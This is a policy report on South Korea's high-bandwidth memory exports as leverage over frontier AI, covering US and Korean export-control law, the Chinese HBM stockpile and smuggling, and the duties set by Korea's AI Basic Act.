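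Seoul could therefore make a threat in 2027 and still have much of its leverage a year later, but it would give up part of its future market by doing so. It would also have trouble using the threat twice. A limit on frontier AI would probably have to last much longer than three years, and by then the countries that had accepted it under pressure could be buying memory elsewhere.

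## Who can legally stop a shipment of memory

If buyers need one to three years to replace Korean memory, a government that can stop its sale can make a serious threat for about that long. The United States already prohibits most sales of HBM on its own to Chinese companies, including HBM that Korean firms make in Korea. The South Korean government has authority over the factories and the border, so it could probably stop a sale to anyone, but it would have to rely on laws written mainly for weapons and trade disputes.

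### From the factory to the data centre

When SK Hynix finishes a stack of HBM4 for an Nvidia accelerator, the stack clears Korean customs and goes to a packaging plant, usually in Taiwan. The finished accelerator goes to a server manufacturer, often in another country, and then to a data centre.

| Stage | What Seoul can do | What Washington can do | What the host country can do |
|---|---|---|---|
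| Loose stack leaves Korea | Refuse a licence or hold the goods at customs | Require a licence, because American tools helped make the stack | – |
| Loose stack is at the packaging plant | Little, beyond enforcing conditions it set on the export | Require a licence to re-export it or pass it to a new user | Block imports and exports |
| Finished accelerator leaves the plant | Very little | Require a licence, depending mainly on the processor's speed | Block exports |
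| Accelerator is in a data centre | Nothing | Require a licence for some services to Chinese companies | Regulate the data centre |

Export-control law lets a government forbid a sale but not order one. While the stack is in Korea, Washington and Seoul can therefore each block a sale that the other would allow. Washington cannot use its export rules to make SK Hynix ship to Nvidia, and Seoul cannot give SK Hynix permission under American law to ship to Huawei.

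### The December 2024 rule

The American restriction took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers had until the end of the month to comply, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The text is in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

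The rule covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which is the rate at which a stack or package delivers data, divided by its area. All the HBM in production at the time exceeded this threshold. Each of the eight HBM4 stacks in Nvidia's Rubin delivers about 2,750 gigabytes a second and measures roughly 11 millimetres on each side, so its density is about ten times the threshold.

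The bureau chose density because chip designers could easily have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by buying more, smaller stacks, each below the limit, at little extra cost. The definition covers any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry's formal HBM standard, so a maker cannot avoid the rule by changing the design slightly and renaming it.

Exporters need a licence to send this memory to Macau or to any country under an American arms embargo, including China. They also need one to sell it anywhere else to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. The bureau's default is to refuse applications involving Chinese companies and to approve those for foreign-owned companies operating in China.

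Companies can avoid the licence requirement in two notable ways. A temporary general licence lets some companies have work done in China on products intended for use elsewhere. The 2024 rule set it to expire for HBM on 31 December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* permanently exempts less advanced memory if the seller is headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country, such as South Korea, and the memory's bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An early HBM2 stack delivered 256 gigabytes a second from about 92 square millimetres, a density of 2.8, and would qualify. HBM3E and HBM4 far exceed the limit.

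The exception has strict conditions even for old memory. The company designing the finished chip must buy the stacks directly from the seller, who must ship them directly to the packaging plant. If an American or allied company runs the plant, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other plant must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks inside. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the seller must stop shipments to that designer or plant until it has an explanation. If it can't find one, it must report the discrepancy to the bureau within 60 days of discovering it.

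### How American law reaches a Korean chip

The licence requirement would do little to Korean HBM if it covered only exports from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends it to foreign products, and the version for AI chips and HBM applies in either of two cases:

1. The product is itself the direct result of certain American technology or software.
2. It comes from a factory that is the direct result of certain American technology or software, or that has a "major component" of which this is true.

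Under the second test, one important machine can be enough to bring a chip under American export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security found American tools so common in chip factories that it could presume any integrated circuit had been made with at least one of them. It formally applied that presumption to the circuits inside chipmaking equipment, but the same finding would cover a Korean memory die. To avoid the rules, Samsung or SK Hynix would have to remove American technology from a production line that now depends on it.

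A product can be within American jurisdiction without needing a licence, because the licence requirement also depends on where the product is going and who will use it. According to the American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US government formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The government kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so it can already claim jurisdiction over Korean HBM on its way to almost any foreign country. To restrict sales to more countries, it would mainly have to add them to the list of destinations that need a licence.

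The 2024 rule gave some allies an exemption for chipmaking equipment if they had similar controls of their own. South Korea did not qualify, according to the Asia Business Daily, because it had not adopted equipment controls as strict as the American ones. The exemption did not cover HBM, so stricter Korean equipment controls would not have freed Korean memory from American licensing.

### Loose memory and finished packages

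The HBM threshold applies to memory sold on its own. Once a packaging plant joins the memory to a processor, the controls on AI chips apply instead, and these depend mainly on how fast the processor can calculate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it treats loose HBM stacks differently from finished chips because Chinese companies can design accelerators but rely on imported HBM to build them, so loose stacks would help China develop its own industry. A finished chip adds only its own computing power, which the government can limit separately. The bureau also wanted to avoid interfering with consumer electronics that contain some HBM. The rule exempts a chip combined with HBM from the HBM threshold only if its main function is processing. A memory maker cannot avoid the threshold by attaching a stack to a simple control chip, because the rule still counts the result as memory.

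This leaves a gap for packages with a lot of memory and a weak processor. The processor may be too slow to trigger the controls on AI chips, but the memory is just as useful to someone who can remove it. The government could have closed the gap by counting the HBM in every package, but it would then have had to license many harmless products.

In January 2026 the US government also began to consider the memory in some finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to review sales to China case by case if a chip's total processing performance, a measure of its arithmetic speed, is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which the Trump administration had decided to let China buy, has a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's Rubin exceed the bandwidth limit. A Chinese company may therefore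 be able to buy an H200 containing six stacks of HBM, although it could not buy any of those stacks separately.

The November 2026 changes also mostly concern finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips going to data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster says this requirement excludes loose HBM. The US government also added licence requirements for AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting conditions.

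Malaysia also imports a lot of Korean HBM. The new requirement probably affects the accelerators that Malaysia imports but not this memory, because it amends a part of the regulations from which the 2024 rule excluded loose HBM.

The November changes also made it harder for chip factories and packaging plants to show that a customer's processor is not a restricted AI chip. The US government wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies abroad. The Commerce Department's conditions apply even to work done in Korea. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times (November 2026) reported fears that the changes would hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking and Korean packaging companies, which had used a faster approval route for designers in third countries.

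### What Washington asked Seoul to do

Fortune (2024) reported in April, before the United States issued the HBM rule, that American officials were pressing South Korea to tighten its controls on chip exports to China. South Korea's trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, was reviewing controls through a group of several countries, which could complicate the American effort.

On 2 September, Cheong said more directly that Korea wanted something in return. Countries and companies trying to comply in good faith should get "some kind of carrots", Cheong said in an interview reported by The Japan Times (2024). Cheong would not name the incentives Seoul wanted or say whether the two governments were already negotiating, according to AJOT's *South Korea wants US carrots for embracing China chip curbs*.

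Estevez, of the Commerce Department, made the request publicly on 10 September at a conference on economic security in Washington, and noted that two of the three companies making HBM were Korean. The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance* quotes Estevez as wanting that capability used "for our own and our allies' needs". Estevez also asked Korea to join controls on quantum computing and advanced chipmaking equipment.

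Cheong, who was at the same conference, neither accepted nor rejected the request. Daum's *US ups pressure on Korea to join China chip curbs* (2024) reports that Cheong expected talks and warned that restrictions could have "a big impact on us". He declined to comment further on a measure Washington had not announced, but noted Estevez's assurance that the United States would address Korean companies' concerns. Korean experts advised the government and the chipmakers to keep negotiating, according to Asia News Network's *US ups pressure on South Korea to join China chip curbs* (2024).

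The companies had less to lose than Cheong's warning suggests. The Asia Business Daily's *US Signals Additional Sanctions on Chinese HBM... Korean Companies on Alert* reported that neither firm sold much HBM to China and most of the large technology companies buying it were elsewhere. The firms worried more that losing Chinese demand would lower prices across the market. DigiTimes put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30%, mostly from older HBM2, though some estimates were lower. Even at 30%, HBM sales to China would have been a small part of Samsung's total sales, because HBM was still a small business for the company in 2024.

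Washington issued its rule twelve weeks after Estevez's speech. DigiTimes reported that Seoul planned to focus on exports that remained legal, especially HBM packaged with processors. The Korean government thus worked within the American restriction and tried to limit the losses. This is weak evidence about what it would do in a more serious dispute, because the sales at stake were small and the request came from its main ally. Still, Washington was able to restrict Korean memory without a Korean law or Seoul's formal consent.

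Seoul has since tried to prepare earlier for such demands. In April 2026 the trade ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with chip, AI and quantum technology companies to hear concerns it could take into negotiations abroad, according to Electronic Times (April 2026). The Korea Economic Institute's *Memory Serves* (2025), by a former Commerce Department adviser, predicted that the Trump administration would seek further export-control concessions from allies. It also argued that Washington would have trouble persuading them unless it shared more of the intelligence and reasoning behind its requests.

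### What Korean law allows

South Korea controls exports mainly through the Foreign Trade Act. Exporters need the trade ministry's permission to sell "strategic items", which the ministry lists to protect international peace and national security. The list largely follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and goods with military uses. The United States set its HBM threshold outside those agreements, so the threshold did not automatically become part of Korean law.

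The ministry can also require a licence for unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons programmes. It used this power heavily after Russia invaded Ukraine. By 2024 its special controls on Russia and Belarus covered more than a thousand kinds of goods, many of them ordinary industrial products. Seoul has therefore restricted commercial exports to particular countries before, but in that case it acted alongside its allies and against a country at war.

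The Act also lets the trade minister restrict or ban exports in special circumstances. In the version in force in 2024, these included war, unfair or discriminatory restrictions on Korean trade, treaty obligations to maintain international peace, and the protection of human life, health and safety. These grounds are broad enough to matter for AI, though lawmakers did not write them with AI in mind.

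The ministry could legally refuse an export over AI safety if it presented the concern as a matter of security. The United States justifies its HBM controls partly on the grounds that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. Seoul could apply the same reasoning to a frontier model trained in the United States, but it would have to explain why an ally's company threatened Korean security. If it feared that developers might lose control of an AI system, the ground of human life and safety would fit better.

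The legal argument for stopping a shipment would be much easier to make if Korea had joined an international agreement limiting frontier AI, because the minister could then stop it to carry out Korea's obligations. The legal basis would therefore be stronger for enforcing limits that states had already accepted than for pressing an unwilling state to accept them.

The Industrial Technology Protection Act restricts the transfer abroad of "national core technologies", which include the design and manufacture of advanced DRAM. A company needs government approval to transfer such technology if the state helped fund it. Otherwise, the company must notify the government, which can stop a transfer that would seriously harm national security. The Act covers knowledge rather than finished goods, so it would not normally apply to the sale of an HBM stack. But it could let Seoul slow the movement of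 HBM production overseas, for instance to SK Hynix's planned plant in Indiana, and so help preserve Korea's position as a supplier.

### Would a ban on an ally survive a challenge?

Samsung or SK Hynix could ask a Korean court to cancel an export ban and to suspend it while the case is heard. The companies would probably argue that the ministry had used its powers for a purpose they were not meant to serve, and that the damage was out of proportion to any benefit. Their case would be stronger if the government had relied on a vague claim about AI risk rather than a documented threat.

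But Korean judges have deferred to the government on security even when businesses suffered badly. In 2016 President Park Geun-hye closed the Kaesong industrial complex in North Korea, where more than a hundred South Korean companies had factories. The companies complained that the government had violated their property rights and lacked a proper legal basis. The Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in 2022. The closure was a response to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests, so a court might be less deferential about a dispute with the United States. Still, the case suggests that a carefully prepared ban would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge.

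Trade agreements would be more awkward. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export bans, and so does the free trade agreement between Korea and the United States. Both have exceptions for essential security interests. The one in the bilateral agreement is particularly broad, because it lets each government take measures that it considers necessary. But Seoul would have trouble using it without declaring that sales to its only treaty ally endangered its security.

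South Korea's past arguments could also count against it. It complained to the World Trade Organization that Japan's 2019 restrictions on chipmaking chemicals misused export controls for political reasons. It withdrew the complaint in 2023 after relations improved, but American lawyers could now make the same case against Korean restrictions on memory exports. A ruling would probably take years, and buyers could replace much of the Korean supply in that time, so the risk of losing would not prevent a ban in the short run.

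### Who can cut off whom

The United States can legally block sales of Korean HBM to China, and it already does. South Korea could impose its own ban, which would matter if the United States relaxed its controls, but it cannot lawfully reopen the Chinese market while those controls remain. This weakens the threat made in the Forethought and Leicht scenarios to divert chips or memory to China, because Samsung and SK Hynix would have to break American law to carry it out. The November 2026 rule includes a warning that foreign companies involved in evasion could lose access to American exports, and that countries tolerating it could face trade restrictions.

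Seoul could deny memory to American buyers without breaking American export law. But little of the memory goes straight from Korea to the United States, so a ban on exports there would miss the memory stacks sent to Taiwan to be packaged for Nvidia. Banning exports to Taiwan would also hit other countries' chip designers. Seoul would therefore need to license sales by customer and final use. This is feasible because makers generally learn during customer approval who will use their memory, but Seoul would have to rely on the packaging plants, or on inspectors in another country, to confirm that the memory reached the approved customer.

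Washington could also deny the memory to American companies. It could require licences to ship Korean stacks to packaging plants abroad, or Congress could limit the companies' data centres and training directly. Those limits could cover accelerators that American companies already own and those built with Micron's memory, neither of which a Korean export ban would affect.

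## What happened after memory sales to China were restricted

The American ban on selling standalone HBM to China, announced in December 2024, is the only real test so far of memory as a tool of AI policy. It tested only the easier kind of restriction, which denies memory to one country. Even so, Chinese developers continued to benefit from Korean memory, first from a stockpile and later also through smugglers, licensed accelerators and data centres abroad.

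### Thirteen million stacks

American officials had signalled the ban for about nine months before announcing it. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and the internet company Baidu used that time to buy 6 million stacks from Samsung. Chinese companies then bought another 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline for sellers to comply. AI Frontiers values those 7 million at over $1 billion, or at least $140 a stack.

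Patel and colleagues also arrive at 13 million but divide it differently. They count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung sold directly, including the 7 million in the last month, and 1.6 million from other suppliers and routes. The matching totals are probably not independent, because Patel and colleagues write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had already published the 13 million figure in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

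Samsung had this much memory to sell because it had largely failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators. Purchases in the final month alone were three and a half times what Patel and colleagues expected China's CXMT to make in all of 2026.

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight memory stacks, so the stockpile of 13 million stacks is enough for about 1.6 million accelerators if every package works, or about 1.1 million if only 70% work. AI Frontiers uses a 70% yield for accelerators with Chinese memory, but does not apply it to those built from the stockpile.

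Epoch AI has estimated how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the memory, or 10.4 million stacks, and that 80% of its packages worked. By the end of 2025 Huawei had produced about 300,000 older accelerators with four stacks each and 610,000 of the 910C. Allowing for failed packages, these would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 of the 910C.

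The stockpile therefore delayed the effect of the ban by more than a year. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, the first full year of the ban. But most of the stockpile is HBM2E, an older generation of memory that does not fit Huawei's newer 950DT, so Huawei can use it only to make more of an old design.

### Smuggling and the price in Shenzhen

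In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a continuing trade in banned memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a broker in Shenzhen as saying one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The smugglers pass the memory off as part of a less sensitive product.

An accelerator usually needs six to eight HBM stacks, so its memory alone would cost $24,000 to $32,000 at $4,000 a stack, according to 한 (2026), in *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*. The four stacks in Huawei's 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sells the finished accelerator for about $20,000.

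The Information also reported that Huawei had told some customers its next leading accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If the report is right, Huawei expects to depend on newly smuggled memory, because the HBM2E left in the stockpile is probably too old for that chip.

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The evidence for the smuggling is thin. Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that The Information's story relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The Information said the extent of the smuggling was unclear. The $4,000 figure comes from one broker, who may have had a reason to quote a high price.

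In an earlier case, Patel and colleagues exposed a suspected smuggling route in 2025, and by September they believed it had closed because the revenues of the companies they suspected had returned to normal. TechRadar reported that one of those companies denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei.

Epoch AI uses the same companies' monthly revenues to estimate how much memory smugglers bring in. It treats any revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte. The table combines that estimate with Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's other sources of memory.

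| Source of memory | Huawei accelerators in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 | 50% |
| Stockpile from 2024 | 280,000 | 19% |
| Stockpile saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 150,000 | 10% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 5% |

On these figures, about two-thirds of the Huawei accelerators that use HBM in 2026 contain foreign memory, most of it Korean. Epoch AI calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. The broker's price of $4,000 a stack is $110 to $170 a gigabyte, depending on the stack's height. A distributor at the start of the chain would receive much less, but if it charged even $30 a gigabyte, the same revenue would imply half as much smuggled memory.

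The trade also puts the Korean firms at risk. 한 reports that The Information suggested they could face American scrutiny if their memory turned up in Chinese accelerators, even if they had not sold it to China. In 2024, after chips made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC turned up in a Huawei product, the US government investigated and ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore have a reason to monitor their customers.

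### Finished accelerators sold under licence

Chinese companies can also get HBM legally inside Nvidia's H200. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the chip to China, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The new licensing policy took effect on 15 January 2026. Sellers had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, send the chips for independent testing in the United States, and vet their customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Because the chips had to enter the country for testing, the government could charge a 25% import tariff on them.

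Sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China started slowly. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 units, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

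Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If these were all H200s at about $30,000 each, Chinese buyers received roughly 80,000 accelerators. Each H200 has six stacks of HBM, so the total would be about 480,000 stacks, or about half the number of stacks from Chinese makers that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use in all of 2026.

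The Chinese government also limited this trade by refusing most H200 deliveries before Nvidia withdrew, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

### Computing rented abroad

Instead of having accelerators in China, Chinese developers can rent computing power over the internet from data centres in other countries. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in the United States on an American company's cloud. Since November 2023, American rules had required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. But a company from another country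 could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

The November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies restricts those companies' access to remote computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using such access to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a delay of 90 days. Either way, the rule is too new for anyone to measure its effects.

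Rented computing was probably worth much more to Chinese developers than the H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Even if only half of the lower figure would have paid for accelerators serving Chinese customers, it would have bought 550,000 of them at the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's B300. Each would be at least twice as powerful as an H100, and together they would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 production, which Epoch AI expects to be equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

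The memory ban did little to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said some of this training may have taken place in data centres abroad. Even with more memory, Huawei's chips might not have been an adequate substitute. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

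### Is the ban working?

The ban has reduced the number of accelerators Huawei can make. In 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million of its 910C accelerators in 2026 if it had enough HBM, and at most 300,000 if it had only Chinese HBM. The higher figure is an upper limit because it assumes that Chinese factories would devote all their advanced processor capacity to Huawei's accelerators. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million is well above 300,000 only because of slower memory, the stockpile and smuggling.

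The price in Shenzhen also suggests that the ban is having an effect, since nobody would pay $4,000 for memory they could buy legally for less. Counterpoint saw the price of HBM4 heading towards $4 a gigabit, or about $1,150 for a 36-gigabyte stack. At that price, Chinese buyers would be paying about three and a half times as much for an older product. But the rise in the smugglers' price over the past year is weaker evidence, because ordinary memory also became several times more expensive.

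The smuggling shows that some memory still reaches China despite the ban, but not how much. A high price is consistent with a small flow, in which a few buyers compete for scarce memory, or with a large flow that hasn't kept up with growing Chinese demand. High prices also attract smugglers, so a ban that causes a severe shortage gives people more reason to break it.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how many stacks enter China. Nobody publishes that number, but several kinds of data would help:

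- **Huawei's output in 2027.** If the stockpile runs out in 2026 as Epoch AI expects, any accelerators with HBM beyond what Chinese makers can supply will probably contain smuggled memory.
- **Teardowns.** The stockpile is mostly HBM2E, so finding Korean HBM3E in a large sample of new Huawei accelerators would point to recent smuggling.
- **The gap between the smugglers' price and the legal price.** If this gap shrinks while Huawei's output grows faster than Chinese memory production, the leak is probably getting larger. A wide gap and flat output would suggest that the ban is holding.
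- **Korean exports.** The Korean government could compare the number of stacks leaving the country with the number that packaging plants put into accelerators for known customers. A persistent difference would indicate how much memory goes missing.

How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the ban. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. This would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible. Even then, Huawei's output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead, the ban can succeed despite considerable leakage.

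Much less smuggling would be enough to undermine a worldwide limit on training. Epoch AI's speculative figure for 2026 is 80,000 Huawei accelerators with smuggled memory, each able to perform about a quadrillion operations a second in a one-byte format. A developer that could use all of them together at 30% of their peak speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about seven weeks. That is the computing threshold for models covered by California's frontier AI law. The memory would be good enough for such a run, but Huawei's software might not be.

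## What Korea's AI Basic Act does and does not restrict

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to determine which models are subject to safety duties, as California's frontier law does. It does not cap training or give the government a say over who may buy Korean memory. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a decree that fills in the details. The Act mainly promotes AI. Of the articles listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), 17 support AI development and industry, and six put duties on companies.

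### Whom the Act covers

The Act regulates "AI business operators", meaning companies, public bodies and individuals that develop AI for others or provide products and services built on it. It also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. A foreign developer can therefore have duties under the Act without an office in Korea.

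Larger foreign companies with no Korean office must appoint a representative in Korea. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance for American exporters, a company needs one if in the previous year it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea over the last three months.

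The science ministry's guidelines do not cover most companies that only use AI in their own work. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the example of a company that buys AI software to choose among job applicants. Under European law, the software's developer and the hiring company must both protect the applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the hiring company counts as a "user" whom the developer must protect, and the applicant gets little protection. Park sits on the presidential AI council and helped shape its proposals to amend the Act, so this criticism comes partly from a participant.

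The Act exempts AI used solely for national defence or security. In November 2026 the presidential council decided to seek a separate law for that field, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### What companies have to do

| Category | Which systems | Main duties | Systems covered in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Systems in listed fields, such as energy, health care, hiring and lending, that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep a human in charge, keep records | No Korean service, according to the government |
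| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance and label the output | Many |
| High-performance AI | Systems above the training threshold that also meet tests of technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks, respond to accidents, report to the ministry | None, according to the government; perhaps a few American models, according to Park |

The high-impact category is much narrower in practice than the list of fields suggests. The ministry's guidelines largely confine it to fully automated systems, so a company can usually stay out of it by having a person make the final decision. Driverless cars could be among the first to qualify. Companies with high-impact systems must also "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's basic rights. The Act sets no penalty for not doing so, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

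The rules for generative AI affect far more companies. Realistic fake images, recordings and videos need a label that people can recognise. Other material that leaves the service needs only a hidden machine-readable mark with a short notice.

### The threshold for frontier models

Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model that uses a trillion weights for every fragment would reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion fragments. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each fragment, so they can train on much more text before reaching it.

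The decree adds two tests: the system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be capable of broadly and seriously affecting life, physical safety or basic rights. In January 2026 the government believed that no model in the world met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Park agrees that no Korean model reaches the computing threshold but says a few American ones probably do. Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

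Both accounts could be right, because a model can meet the computing test but not another. Or the ministry may not have confirmed figures that developers keep secret. Either way, whether the duties apply depends largely on a developer's own count of its training operations.

The threshold also misses some of the most capable models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Park points out that models now also gain ability from the computing they do while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

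The developer of a covered model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. Under the draft rules described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a developer would have to report every year, as well as within three months of confirmation that a model is covered, one month of a major change or new risk, and seven days of a serious incident. The frontier duties do not include getting permission before training, and the Act does not set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

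### Penalties, the grace period and amendments

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to correct or suspend what it is doing. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, so for a large developer the order to suspend is the more serious threat. New York's frontier AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

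The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, which it may extend. During that time it will generally neither investigate nor fine companies, except in cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. The enforcement powers were therefore largely unused in 2026.

The amendments that took effect or passed in 2026 mostly promote AI. The Asia Business Daily reported that measures to encourage AI in the public sector would take effect on 21 July. In October the science ministry announced an amendment that requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data, according to Newspim.

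Some pending bills would go further on safety. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One bill, from opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

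The presidential council wants ministries to clarify companies' existing duties rather than add new ones. It made an exception for cases where AI misuse actually threatens lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate. In those cases, the government would legislate quickly.

### Does any of this reach memory?

None of the Act's article titles mentions chips, memory or exports. The closest connection is the definition of "AI technology", which includes the hardware needed to run AI, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Memory could therefore qualify for the Act's support programmes. But the safety duties fall on AI business operators, and a company is one only if it provides AI or something built on it. HBM stores data but makes no predictions or decisions, so Samsung and SK Hynix don't acquire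 safety duties by selling it, though Samsung may have duties for the AI features on its phones.

The Act also does not let the government make memory chip supply depend on a buyer's safety conduct. If OpenAI failed to submit a required safety report, the science ministry could order the company to comply and fine it, but could not order Samsung to withhold memory. The trade ministry licenses exports under a different law, which does not refer to the duties in the AI Basic Act.

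The National Assembly could connect the two laws by requiring a licence for all HBM exports and letting the trade minister refuse one if the final user fails a safety test. The test would have to look at a developer's general conduct, such as whether it lets outsiders examine its models and reports accidents promptly. The reports that frontier developers must file would not be enough, because they describe existing models, while memory shipped today may train models that do not exist yet.

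The Act may not cover a company that keeps its most capable model for its own research, even if the model runs on Korean memory, because the company might have no effect on the Korean market. The new law would therefore also need to apply to anyone using a large amount of that memory, wherever they do business.

Tracing the memory would be harder than writing the test, because Seoul would have to follow the chips past the packaging plant to the developers who rent computing power from cloud companies. Each buyer along the way would have to promise not to serve a developer Seoul had rejected. Seoul would also need someone to judge foreign developers. The Korean AI Safety Institute could do this only if those developers cooperated or if it accepted the findings of another country's institute.

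Kim Sung-won's bill would provide one part of such a system, the power to identify dangerous models, but it concerns safety management and cyber threats, not exports.

### The arguments over the Act

Companies complain most about not knowing who has to do what. The American technology trade group CCIA (2025) objected in October that the draft decree used "AI business operator" too broadly. It wanted separate duties for developers and for companies that build AI into their services. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposed limiting the definition of an AI system to machine-learning systems with parameters unknown to the provider or user.

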